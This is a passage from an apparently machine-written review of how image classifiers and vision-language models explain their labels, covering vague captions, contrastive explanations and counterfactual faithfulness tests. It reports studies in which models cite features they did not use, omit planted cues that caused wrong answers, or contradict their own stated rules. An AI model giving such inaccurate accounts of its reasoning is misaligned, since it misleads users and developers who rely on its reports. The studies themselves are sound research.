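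All three models are now old. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which supplied the answers in the main study with people, dates from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from early 2025. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA was right 69.6% of the time and GPT-4o 91.0%. A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers, so a warning would help less often than in a test where half the answers are wrong. The remaining mistakes may also be harder for a verifier to detect.

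### Persuasive falsehoods

If a good explanation is one that serves the person who gets it, a convincing falsehood might seem to qualify. Kolářová and Schmude acknowledge that someone can adjust a normative justification to satisfy readers while the system discriminates against them. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an employer whose software rejects applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The employer says it hires nearby residents to support the local economy, which many people would accept as a reason, but its real motive may be to exclude poorer applicants or ethnic minorities.

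Defenders of the pragmatic view can reply that an explanation can satisfy people without serving them. Someone who asks whether a bird's label is right wants the truth about the bird, so a false explanation that ends their doubts has not served them. This is a good reply, but it means that researchers cannot judge an explanation by how satisfying or plausible people rate it. They need tests that a persuasive but false explanation would fail, and each available test detects a different fault.

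| Measure | Detects a false claim about the picture | Detects evidence that fits other answers equally well | Detects a reason that the system did not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or acceptance | No | No | No |
| Visual fidelity | Yes, if the verifier reads the picture correctly | No | No |
| Contrastiveness | No | Yes, for the listed alternatives | No |
| Accuracy of people's decisions | Only if it leads to mistakes | Only if it leads to mistakes | No |
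| Experiments on the system | No | No | Yes |

Visual fidelity is the most direct protection against invented details. Experts checked 210 of its questions and judged about 95% to be grounded in the explanation and the image. They also judged about 95% of the verifier's answers to be correct. However, the scores agreed only moderately with two experts' overall judgments of explanations, and a verifier that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks would mark those mistakes as correct.

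Neither of He and colleagues' scores tests whether the explanation gives the model's real reasons. For A-OKVQA and VizWiz, they had each model answer first and then explain its answer. They say this ensures that the explanation reflects the model's own line of thought, but a model could choose an answer for one reason and then write down another. If the picture supported the second reason, both scores could be high.

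An explanation that misstates what the classifier responded to may do no harm to someone who only wants to know whether a bird is a western grebe, but it can harm someone who wants to change or contest a decision. A loan applicant who is told that income was the problem might spend a year earning more, apply again and be refused again, because the system had been responding to the applicant's address.

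## Why generic captions fail, and whether stronger models change that

A caption can be accurate and still give the reader no reason to accept a label. The permissive view counts such a caption as an explanation, but views that require class relevance or a contrast do not. If captions failed only because early systems wrote short, vague ones, better models could supply the missing detail and this disagreement would hardly matter.

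### What can be wrong with a true caption

"A large bird with a white neck, on water" describes the western grebe in the photograph, but it also fits a swan or an albatross, so it is too general to support any one label.

Extra detail helps only if it distinguishes the class from similar ones. "A slender black-and-white waterbird with a long neck, a yellow bill and a red eye" distinguishes a western grebe from most other birds, but not from Clark's grebe, because it omits whether the black cap comes down around the eye.

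A caption can also include true details that are irrelevant to the label, such as an overcast sky or ripples around the bird. A reader who knows little about grebes cannot tell that the red eye is evidence and the ripples are not.

The measure of class relevance in the 2016 bird system would not detect this padding. With the invented figures for three species, "a white neck and a red eye" gives the western grebe a probability of 0.88. Suppose that the sky is overcast in 40% of the photographs of each species. Adding "under an overcast sky" multiplies every species' figure by 0.4, which cancels out:

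$$\frac{0.855\times0.4}{(0.855+0.019+0.095)\times0.4}=0.88$$

The longer sentence is just as true of the image and points just as strongly to the class, so it meets both requirements Hendricks and colleagues set. Salmon's test of relevance would exclude the mention of the sky.

### Why the most likely caption is vague

Standard training rewards a captioning system for giving a high probability to the words that people wrote. Suppose that the first feature people mention in a western grebe is the white neck 60% of the time, the red eye 15% of the time and something else 25% of the time. If the system gives these three options the probabilities $p$, $q$ and $r$, its average loss is

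$$-(0.60\log p+0.15\log q+0.25\log r)$$

This is lowest when the probabilities match people's habits, at 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. Training therefore leaves a reasonable chance that the red eye is mentioned. But captioning systems have usually searched for the most probable sentence, and in this example that sentence always starts with the white neck. They do the same for an albatross, whose neck is also white, so the two birds get similar captions.

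Human captions are already a weak source, since the 2016 sentence classifier could identify the species from only 22% of them. Searching for the most probable sentence makes the problem worse, as Vedantam and colleagues found in experiments with birds. Even when they ignored the second species, choosing from a few randomly sampled sentences gave results closer to people's contrastive sentences than that search did.

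### Two photographs and one caption

Vedantam and colleagues also measured how much vague captions hurt readers' ability to tell apart two similar everyday photographs from the COCO collection. People read a caption that a system had written for one photograph of the pair and chose the photograph it was more likely to describe. Guessing would be right half the time. Some captions came from a standard system, and others came from the same word-by-word search as the contrastive bird captions, with a second photograph in place of the second species.

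| People who chose the right picture | Standard caption | Contrastive caption |
|---|---|---|
| Easier pairs | 74.6% | 89.0% |
| Harder pairs | 52.5% | 74.1% |

The researchers made the easier pairs by matching each photograph with the one that an image classifier represented most similarly. People chose the wrong picture about a quarter of the time when they read a standard caption, and 11% of the time when they read a contrastive one.

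The harder pairs were the 1,000 whose standard captions shared the most words. In 539 of them the two captions were identical, so people who read the standard caption could only guess. The 52.5% figure therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. If people judged all 1,000, they would have guessed right on about 270 of the pairs with identical captions and been right on about 55% of the other 461. The 21.6-point gain from contrastive captions is probably inflated for the same reason, so the 14.4-point gain on the easier pairs is a better guide to how much they help.

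This is good evidence that the standard captions of 2017 often fitted two pictures equally well, but less direct evidence about labels. In one pair, the standard caption put a giraffe next to a tree, and the contrastive caption put it next to a wooden fence. The fence helps identify the photograph but does not help distinguish a giraffe from an okapi. A caption can therefore do well in this experiment by mentioning a detail that has no bearing on the label. Pushing the system to make captions distinctive also caused mistakes, such as describing a stop sign as a police officer directing traffic.

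### Large vision-language models in 2024

Large vision-language models write much fuller captions than the systems of 2017. *Finer* (Kim and Ji, 2024) tested whether three such models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, could identify fine-grained categories and list their distinguishing features. On wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, GPT-4V named the broadest group, such as "bird", every time. It named a narrower group, such as "parrot", 83% of the time, and the exact category 19% of the time. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 97%, 41% and 2% on the same three tasks.

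Kim and Ji then had the models list the distinctive physical attributes of each category, starting from either its name or a photograph, and compared the lists with attributes taken from Wikipedia. On a measure of shared words, GPT-4V scored 24.3 from names and 22.7 from photographs. On AlignScore, which is more sensitive to meaning, it scored 10.5 and 5.1. The other two models also did better from names on both measures.

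Kim and Ji conclude that the models have knowledge about these categories that they fail to use when given a picture. The comparison favours names, however, because Wikipedia describes a species in general, so a model that correctly left out a feature hidden in the photograph would lose points. In another of their experiments, which avoids this problem, LLaVA-1.5 identified categories more often from a written list of attributes than from a photograph, so it had learned which features go with which names.

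When Kim and Ji told GPT-4V to list the most distinctive visible attributes before naming the category, its accuracy rose from 19% to 53%. A general instruction to reason step by step raised it only to 20%, or to 24% with three worked examples. The sample may have been small, since 19% and 53% correspond almost exactly to 12 and 34 right answers out of 64, but chance would still be an unlikely explanation for such a large difference. Picking out distinctive features seems to have been a separate step that GPT-4V could take but often didn't unless told to. The instruction to list distinctive attributes did not help LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP.

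In *Exploring the Distinctiveness and Fidelity of the Descriptions*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied Open-Flamingo, IDEFICS and MiniGPT-4, three models that were already fairly weak for their time. They asked each model for the main visual features of the object in a picture, such as a bird. They then found the most similar description in a collection of descriptions of labelled pictures and checked whether the two pictures had the same label. All three models did poorly on CUB, a dataset of birds, but well on cars, where naming the brand and model is often sufficient.

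Open-Flamingo's descriptions were the most distinctive overall, partly because they were often just labels. Huang and colleagues quote one description of an otterhound that consisted of a photo credit and the name of another breed, the Airedale terrier. A name can make a text distinctive without giving any evidence for the label, so the researchers also measured fidelity, or how well each description matched its picture. MiniGPT-4 did best on fidelity, both on automatic measures and in people's ratings of a small sample.

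### Whether newer models can read the deciding feature

A model can mention the deciding feature reliably only if it can read that feature from the picture. In their June 2026 benchmark, Yu and colleagues tested open models such as InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 alongside two closed ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash. They also included the older Gemini-2.0-flash, which makes it possible to see what changed between versions. These are the average scores on multiple-choice questions about the birds in CUB:

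| Type of feature | InternVL3 | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 47.4% | 47.2% | 61.2% |
| Pattern | 50.1% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| Shape | 31.0% | 48.8% | 47.2% |
| Bill length | 71.0% | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Size | 52.6% | 52.7% | 55.9% |

The newer Gemini model, Gemini-3.5-flash, was much better than its predecessor at colour and bill length but no better at shape. The averages also combine very different scores. It was right 71% of the time about throat colour, 50% about eye colour and 23% about tail shape. On eye colour it did worse than its predecessor (60%) and InternVL3 (85%). These scores may reflect the questions as much as the models, because a model that usually answered "black" would probably do well on eye colour. For a western grebe, though, the eye is one of the features a reader most needs to hear about.

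Yu and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to training text, which often gives only a broad description of a picture that shows a particular species or model of car. They trained a simple classifier on LLaVA's internal summaries of CUB photographs. Its accuracy was 79.8% with the original summaries, but only 73.2% after LLaVA's training had fitted them to text. When they repeated the fitting with long, detailed captions, accuracy rose to 73.9%, recovering only about a tenth of the loss. Text that named the exact class raised it to 75.1%.

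A model's scores on general tests do not show how well it handles such distinctions. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 open models on five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday objects, flowers, pets and food. Two models that both averaged about 48% on general visual questions scored 77.3% and 58.1% on these. Another model, Molmo, scored 68.4%, while its image network scored 86.7% on its own. Much of the information Molmo needed was present in the system but didn't reach its answers.

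Open models still had this difficulty in November 2026. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* covers 18 of them, whose accuracy fell from 0.72 for an organism's phylum, a very broad group, to 0.12 for its scientific name. BioCLIP-2, a specialised biology model, reached 0.544 on scientific names. The 18 models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, so their scores may understate what they can do.

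### The strongest models of late 2026

Results from small open models are weak evidence about the best systems. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading general-purpose models in September 2026. On fine-grained discrimination, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 86.1, while the other five ranged from 64.0 for Kimi K3 to 77.0 for Muse Spark 1.3. People scored 96.5. The benchmarks did not include CUB, so the result doesn't show how well Astra would distinguish two grebe species.

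The gap was much wider in some specialised fields. On microscope images of diseased tissue, Astra scored 23.8, against 57.1 for a specialist system and 82.0 for people. Rasheed and colleagues observed that models could often locate a cell nucleus but struggled to identify its type, much like finding the grebe's head without recognising which edge of the cap matters.

Astra does very well when the classes are less alike and it has a list of them. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) reports that Astra correctly classified every machine part in the main experiments, from simple nuts and brackets to a complex bearing.

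The failures of 2024 therefore don't establish a limit on current models. Astra probably omits deciding features less often than GPT-4V did, at least for familiar subjects. But classification accuracy is only indirect evidence of this, because a model can choose the right label and still omit the deciding feature from its caption.

### Whether a long enough caption explains

Defenders of captions can reasonably reply that a model should describe everything it sees, since the deciding feature will then be somewhere in the text. Machine-written captions already contain enough information for a text classifier to name the species in 77% of CUB photographs. *CaptionQA* (2025) similarly judges captions by how well they support later tasks. On such a measure, adding details can only help, as long as they are true and the program that uses the caption can find what it needs.

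A human reader may not be able to find the distinguishing feature in a caption. Suppose a caption lists 20 true features, but only the edge of the cap separates the western grebe from Clark's grebe. An experienced birdwatcher will notice that feature at once, and a text classifier can use it if it has learned from training how often each feature occurs in each class. A novice picking a feature at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the right one and would have no way of recognising it.

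The novice also lacks a fact about another species, which no description of the photograph contains. "The black cap surrounds the eye, whereas on Clark's grebe it stops above it" is much shorter than the list of 20 features, but it explains the label because it compares the two species. A longer caption would not add this comparison if it still described only the photograph.

Longer captions also have more room for error. If a model identifies each feature correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a caption with three features is entirely correct 86% of the time ($0.95^3$), and one with 20 features only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$).

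Huang and colleagues saw this kind of problem when they raised the maximum length of descriptions from 30 to 70, presumably tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce). IDEFICS's descriptions became steadily less distinctive, while MiniGPT-4's improved at first and then got worse. The longer texts often ended with remarks such as "There is a blue sky", which were irrelevant and could be false.

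But length was only part of the problem. When the researchers showed a model four good GPT-4 descriptions as examples, the share of long descriptions that led to the right label rose from 17.0% to 22.9% on one set of pictures and from 10.4% to 19.6% on another. A stronger model might use the extra length to describe useful features, so the decline that Huang and colleagues found is weak evidence against long captions today.

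The reply works best for readers who already know the classes. An ornithologist may prefer a long, accurate description to a single reason because they can use it to check several alternatives at once. Other readers need someone to choose the reason for them, and a capable model can do this if instructed to. *From Glance to Focus* (2026) includes such an instruction for recording what a category looks like. It requires one to three checkpoints in order of importance, each naming a part to inspect and the most distinctive evidence to look for there, and the result must be "not a general description".

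A user can also help by naming the alternatives, but the wording matters. Yu and colleagues added misleading remarks to questions about CUB photographs, such as that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 71% to 29% on true-or-false questions, but only from 74% to 63% on multiple-choice questions, where the options always included the right answer. Someone who wonders whether the grebe is really an albatross may therefore get a better answer by listing both birds than by suggesting one.

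## Whether evidence the system did not use can explain its decision

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "western grebe", but only because of the lake behind the bird. A second model receives the photograph and the label and writes "because it has a red eye". The eye is red, so people who want a justification for the label can accept the sentence, but people who want to know what caused the classifier's decision have to reject it.

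This mismatch can occur in any system with a separate text generator. That is why Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tied CAuSE to the classifier's hidden state, and Yamauchi and colleagues designed TEXTER to start from the features that raised the score. A large vision-language model produces both the label and the stated reason, but that reason may still differ from what determined the label.

### An explainer given the wrong label

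Hendricks and colleagues tested how much their 2016 explainer depended on the label. They gave it photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, labelling each photograph with each of the three species names in turn. The explainer wrote a fluent "because" sentence for all nine combinations. When the swallow was labelled "painted bunting", the sentence cited "a red belly and a blue head", colours that were not in the photograph.

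The photograph still had some influence. Given the label "Baltimore oriole", the explainer mentioned orange for the oriole and the bunting but not for the swallow. Hendricks and colleagues also note that when the oriole was labelled "painted bunting", the explainer mentioned red and yellow, which are close to the bird's real yellow-orange. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the label alone could have produced that sentence. The explainer wrote exactly the same one, including a green head, for the real painted bunting.

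The test shows that such an explainer will produce a justification for whatever label it receives. The sentence was right to change with the label, because different claims need different features to support them. The fault is that the explainer cited colours that are not in the picture, which a reader can check by looking. The test doesn't show what the classifier used, since the researchers changed only the label given to the text generator. Three photographs are too few to estimate how often the explainer cites features that are not there.

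If an explainer can justify almost any label, its producing an explanation is only weak evidence that the label is correct. Suppose it finds a true supporting feature for 95% of correct labels and 80% of wrong ones, and nine labels in ten are correct. An explanation then multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19, which raises the probability from 90% to only 91%. The reader therefore has to weigh the particular feature the explanation cites. In the invented figures for three species, a red eye favours the western grebe over the albatross by 45 to 1, regardless of who or what points it out.

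Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on later models in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, but removed the evidence instead of changing the label. They replaced the images with blank ones in 60 Italian medical examination questions that required an image. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 79.5% for GPT-5-mini, from 82.8% to 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 81.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because it often refused to answer.

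The models also described medical findings in the blank images. For example, GPT-5-mini correctly answered that a chest X-ray showed electrodes and cited their regular spacing, although it had no X-ray. The spacing can't have caused the answer because it wasn't in the input. The written question probably contained enough clues to answer correctly. The experiment doesn't show that the models ignore images when they have them, since a model might rely on the text only when there is no image.

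### Editing out the cited feature

A more direct test is to change the feature that a model cites and see what happens. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this in five steps, which would work as follows for the grebe:

1. The model looks at the photograph, answers "western grebe", and then gives its reason, "because it has a red eye".
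2. A language model picks out the visual feature that the reason depends on and writes an instruction for changing it.
3. An image editor turns the eye brown and tries to leave everything else alone.
4. The first model sees the edited photograph and answers and explains again.
5. A language model acts as judge. It gives 1 or 0 for whether the new answer is consistent with the edit, and 1 or 0 for whether the new explanation reflects it.

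The score for each edit is the product of the two judgments:

$$\text{CCS}_i=\text{PCS}_i\times\text{NCC}_i$$

PCS is the judgment of the answer, NCC is the judgment of the explanation, and the final score, CCS, is the average over all edits. In one example, a model identified a sport as rugby and cited the oval ball as the reason. After the editor replaced the ball with a round football, the model still answered "rugby" and cited the oval ball, so it scored 0.

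Ding and colleagues tested five models on 120 questions about everyday photographs, with one edit for each.

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation fits the edit | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

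Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed about a third of the tests. Its lead is less certain, because its score of 0.674 came from a test in which another Gemini model chose the edits and judged the results. When Qwen3-235B did both jobs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.555, about the same as InternVL3 and Qwen 2.5 VL in the table. Changing the image editor lowered the score less, from 0.674 to 0.657 with the Gemini judge.

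The judge read the editing instruction but did not see the edited picture. If the editor had failed to replace the rugby ball, a model that correctly reported an oval ball would still have scored 0. Even when the edit works, a score of 0 is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the ball and recognised rugby from the players' clothes, which would make its explanation unfaithful. Or it may have mistaken the round ball for an oval one and based its answer on that, which would make its explanation false about the picture but faithful to the model.

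*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) dealt with some of these problems. A program now locates the feature and accepts an edit only if it changes more than 10% of that region and less than 30% of the rest of the picture. The researchers used 300 questions, including some about driving and spatial positions, and allowed up to two edits for each. Six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the highest. Two people judged 100 of the edited cases and agreed on 88. The automatic judge matched them on 83 of those 88, so it now seems reasonably reliable. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the researchers chose questions they expected to be sensitive to edits, so the scores don't estimate how often explanations fail in ordinary use.

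### Several features that are each enough

In the 2025 version, changing a feature that the explanation cited as decisive had to change the output predictably. This is too strict when several features are each enough to produce the output. Suppose a classifier outputs "western grebe" if it detects a red eye, a long white neck or a lake, and an image contains all three. Changing only one of them, such as by turning the eye brown, leaves the label unchanged. Someone who edited one feature at a time would conclude that none of the three mattered, although removing all of them would change the label.

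The 2026 version therefore accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence still supports it. For example, a model that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen may still answer "car" after the headlights are removed, but it must stop citing them. This is fairer to the model, but it changes what the test measures, because Ding and colleagues now define a feature as necessary if the scene would no longer support the answer once that feature is edited out, regardless of what the model computed internally.

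The classifier that relies on the lake could pass this test. After the edit turns the eye brown, it still outputs "western grebe" because the lake is still there, and the second model writes "because it has a long white neck". The answer and the explanation both fit the edited picture. The test changes only features that the explanation cites, so it leaves the lake unchanged. The method can therefore catch a model that keeps citing something no longer in the picture, but it can easily miss a cause that the explanation leaves out. Ding and colleagues partly accept this when they write that passing doesn't prove that an explanation reflects the model's internal causal process.

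Investigators can look for combinations of features instead. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, 2026) describes algorithms that list all the minimal sets of concepts that are causally relevant to an output, erasing concepts to establish the causal connection. For the classifier with three sufficient features, one kind of answer would be that the eye, the neck or the lake is enough on its own. Another would be that the label changes only when all three are removed. The search gets harder as features are added, because three features have only 7 non-empty combinations but ten have 1,023.

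*OCCAM* (2026) uses a less demanding method. It finds the three concepts that most influence a classifier, then removes one, two and finally all three from each picture. Accuracy fell at every stage for all the image-text models tested. Removing several concepts together makes it less likely that a backup feature hides the effect of the others, but accuracy would probably fall somewhat whenever more of a picture was removed.

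### Tests with a known cause

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by controlling the cause themselves. The Waterbirds dataset is similar to the case of the grebe and the lake. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the dataset's creators pasted pictures of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and a system has to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird.

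Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave these pictures to twelve vision-language models that wrote out their reasoning. They compared accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings with accuracy on birds in the wrong ones, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the written reasoning relied on the background. These are the results for four of the models:

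| Model | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, wrong background | Reasoning that relied on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% | 64% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97% | 49% | 41% |

The background affected every model, and most of the written reasons mentioned it, so stated reasons sometimes report a real cause. However, more than half of Llama's reasons didn't give the background as a factor, even though its accuracy fell by 48 percentage points on the wrong background.

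The same researchers tested whether models use a celebrity's gender to decide whether the person has blond hair, since more of the blond people in the photographs are women. Eleven of the twelve models never gave gender as a reason, and the other did so in 1% of cases. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, such as using a lake to identify a waterbird. This may be right, but gender also had much less effect on accuracy, often only two or three percentage points, so it could have been the true reason for fewer decisions.

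*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest of the recent tests, because the researchers introduced the suspected cause themselves. They selected 50 scenes in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly named the colour of a shape, then added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong answer, without changing the shape. The model then gave the endorsed answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those it did not mention the marks. In one case it reported that a purple shape was red. Because only the marks had changed, they very likely caused the errors.

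When the researchers added a written hint that endorsed the same wrong answer, errors rose to 49, but only 6 were silent, meaning that the explanation mentioned neither cue. The small number of silent errors is weak evidence of greater honesty, because 35 of the 49 explanations mentioned only the written hint. In at least 29 of those 35 scenes, the marks alone had been enough to produce the error, so in those scenes the explanations named one sufficient cause and omitted another. When the researchers instructed the model to give its evidence and acknowledge any cues, no silent errors remained on 40 matched scenes, but the number of errors stayed at 39.

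The result varies by model. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, followed the marks in only 8 of 48 scenes and mentioned them in 6 of those 8. All four models in the main experiments were fairly small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Models can also state a rule and then give answers that contradict it. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) made partly coloured line drawings of objects. They asked models what share of an object must be red for it to count as red, and then asked what colour the object was. For one apple, GPT-5-mini set a threshold of 50% and described the apple as mostly white, but still answered "red". Its answers contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects strongly associated with a particular colour.

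Models followed their rules more often for abstract shapes, which have no usual colour, than for familiar objects. After the researchers allowed for differences between the drawings, the gap was 25 to 32 percentage points for four models but only 5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Knowing that apples are red therefore seems to have influenced the answers, although the stated rule concerned only the share of coloured pixels.

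Two other studies help show how informative stated reasons are. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examined models whose reasoning combines text with visual evidence. Altering the text changed the answers significantly, but altering the visual evidence left them nearly unchanged. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) found more favourable results in a test of ten models. When a model reported that it lacked text or an image it needed, the report was usually correct. But the models rarely made such reports, and they underestimated how much restoring the missing material would change their answers.

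### When truth about the bird is enough

Defenders of justification can accept all these results and reply that many people don't need to know what caused the decision. Someone who uses *MAviS* (2026), a question-answering system for more than 1,000 bird species, probably wants to learn about birds. If the system's answer mentions the red eye of a western grebe, the learner can look for a red eye next time, even if the system didn't use the eye to identify the bird.

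The same is true of someone who checks one label against the photograph and a field guide. Their conclusion would be just as well supported if the classifier had chosen the label at random.

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an explanation's content can help with this kind of check. In the study, four models classified pictures from a few examples and explained their choices, and another model scored the explanations. Explanations that named features distinguishing the chosen class from the others tended to accompany correct labels. But the scoring model was given both the picture and the label, so it may have scored some explanations lower because it detected that the label was wrong. Asking for explanations also affected the labels, and accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with the most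 formal kind.

People often explain their decisions with evidence they may not have used. An experienced birdwatcher may recognise a western grebe at a glance and only afterwards mention the yellow bill, the red eye and the black cap. The birdwatcher may not know which of these features, if any, they relied on. A beginner would still find the explanation useful, and few people would call it dishonest.

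Nemitz and colleagues' experiment with 173 people suggests that human reports of this kind can be quite inaccurate. People who stated their rule first said on average that an object had to be 60% coloured to count as having that colour, but they switched at about 33%. Those who stated it last said 52% on average and switched at about 26%. Nemitz and colleagues conclude that people do follow their rules but overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured. However, in earlier research they cite, people overestimated by 10% to 20%, which seems too little to explain the whole difference. Someone who relied on the stated rules would often have predicted these people's answers wrongly, even though the answers were consistent and sensible.

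The comparison with an expert is limited because the reasons an expert gives afterwards can still correct the label. A birdwatcher who looks again and sees the heavy bill of a loon will withdraw the name "western grebe". In the lake case, the second model might detect the heavy bill, but the classifier would still output "western grebe". The expert's reasons also deserve some trust because the expert has presumably identified grebes in many settings, whereas the classifier was shown grebes only on lakes.

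### When the cause is needed

Developers need the cause to predict a classifier's next error. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier outputs "western grebe" whenever there is water and something else whenever there isn't. A developer who believes the explanation "because it has a red eye" will make the following predictions for four photographs of western grebes:

| Photograph | Prediction from the red eye | Actual output |
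|---|---|---|
| Eye visible, on water | Western grebe | Western grebe |
| Eye hidden, on water | Another label | Western grebe |
| Eye visible, on a beach | Western grebe | Another label |
| Eye hidden, on a beach | Another label | Another label |

The prediction is right for the original photograph, where the eye is visible and the bird is on water, so that photograph can't reveal the problem. The prediction is wrong for two of the others, and the developer would not expect the error in the third row.

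*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) shows how a causal account can help developers. Its classifiers use features that a language model wrote as small programs, so a person can read what each one measures. One classifier mislabelled a land bird on a water background. Two of the three features most influential in that decision were designed to detect vegetation. The classifier also had features for the bird, including one that measured reddish pixels in the centre of the picture, but the trained predictor did not use them. A separate explainer could have truthfully cited the bird's colour and still misled the developer about the cause of the error. Once developers know that the background is responsible, they can train on pictures with swapped backgrounds.

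The same argument applies to bias. If gender affects a decision about hair colour, the person's hair may still provide a true and relevant reason for the label. Checking that reason against the photograph would not reveal gender's influence. An investigator would have to compare results for men and women, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did.

### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is precise, because both sides can accept that the red eye supports the label without explaining the output. Hendricks and colleagues set out only to justify labels, so a sentence that invents a colour is evidence that they failed at their task, but one that omits the cause of the output is not.

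Some of the remaining confusion comes from different uses of the word "faithful". *Journey Before Destination* (2025) calls a step in a model's reasoning visually faithful if it is grounded in the image. Another researcher might call the same step unfaithful because it had no effect on the answer, without contradicting the paper.

Defenders and opponents of justification disagree about what a system may leave its users to assume. "This is a western grebe because it has a red eye" can be about the bird, but a person who has just seen a classifier produce the label may well take it to be about the classifier. Defenders can avoid this misunderstanding by changing the wording to "Evidence for this label: the eye is red." Opponents can reply that many users will still trust the classifier more on the next photograph, even though the evidence gives them no reason to. Researchers could test on users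 whether the new wording prevents this.

People can also disagree about how useful a justification is to someone who can't check it. A blind user who asks about a photograph depends on the explainer to report features truthfully and to mention any that count against the label. An explainer whose task is to support the label has no reason to mention a loon's heavy bill. Explaining the classifier faithfully would not solve this problem, because a classifier that relied on the lake would not have used the bill either. The user needs an independent assessment of the bird, which may contradict the label.

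Finally, it can be unclear whether a system "used" a feature. Suppose the classifier relies on the lake when the image contains one and on the bird's red eye when it doesn't. For a grebe on a lake, the eye makes no difference to the label. A strict causal account of that decision would leave out the eye, but a developer who wants to predict how the classifier will label a grebe on a beach needs to know about it. Specifying the question as "Why did the system output this label?" does not settle whether to include the eye, because that depends on whether an explanation of one decision should also cover what the system would have done in other circumstances.
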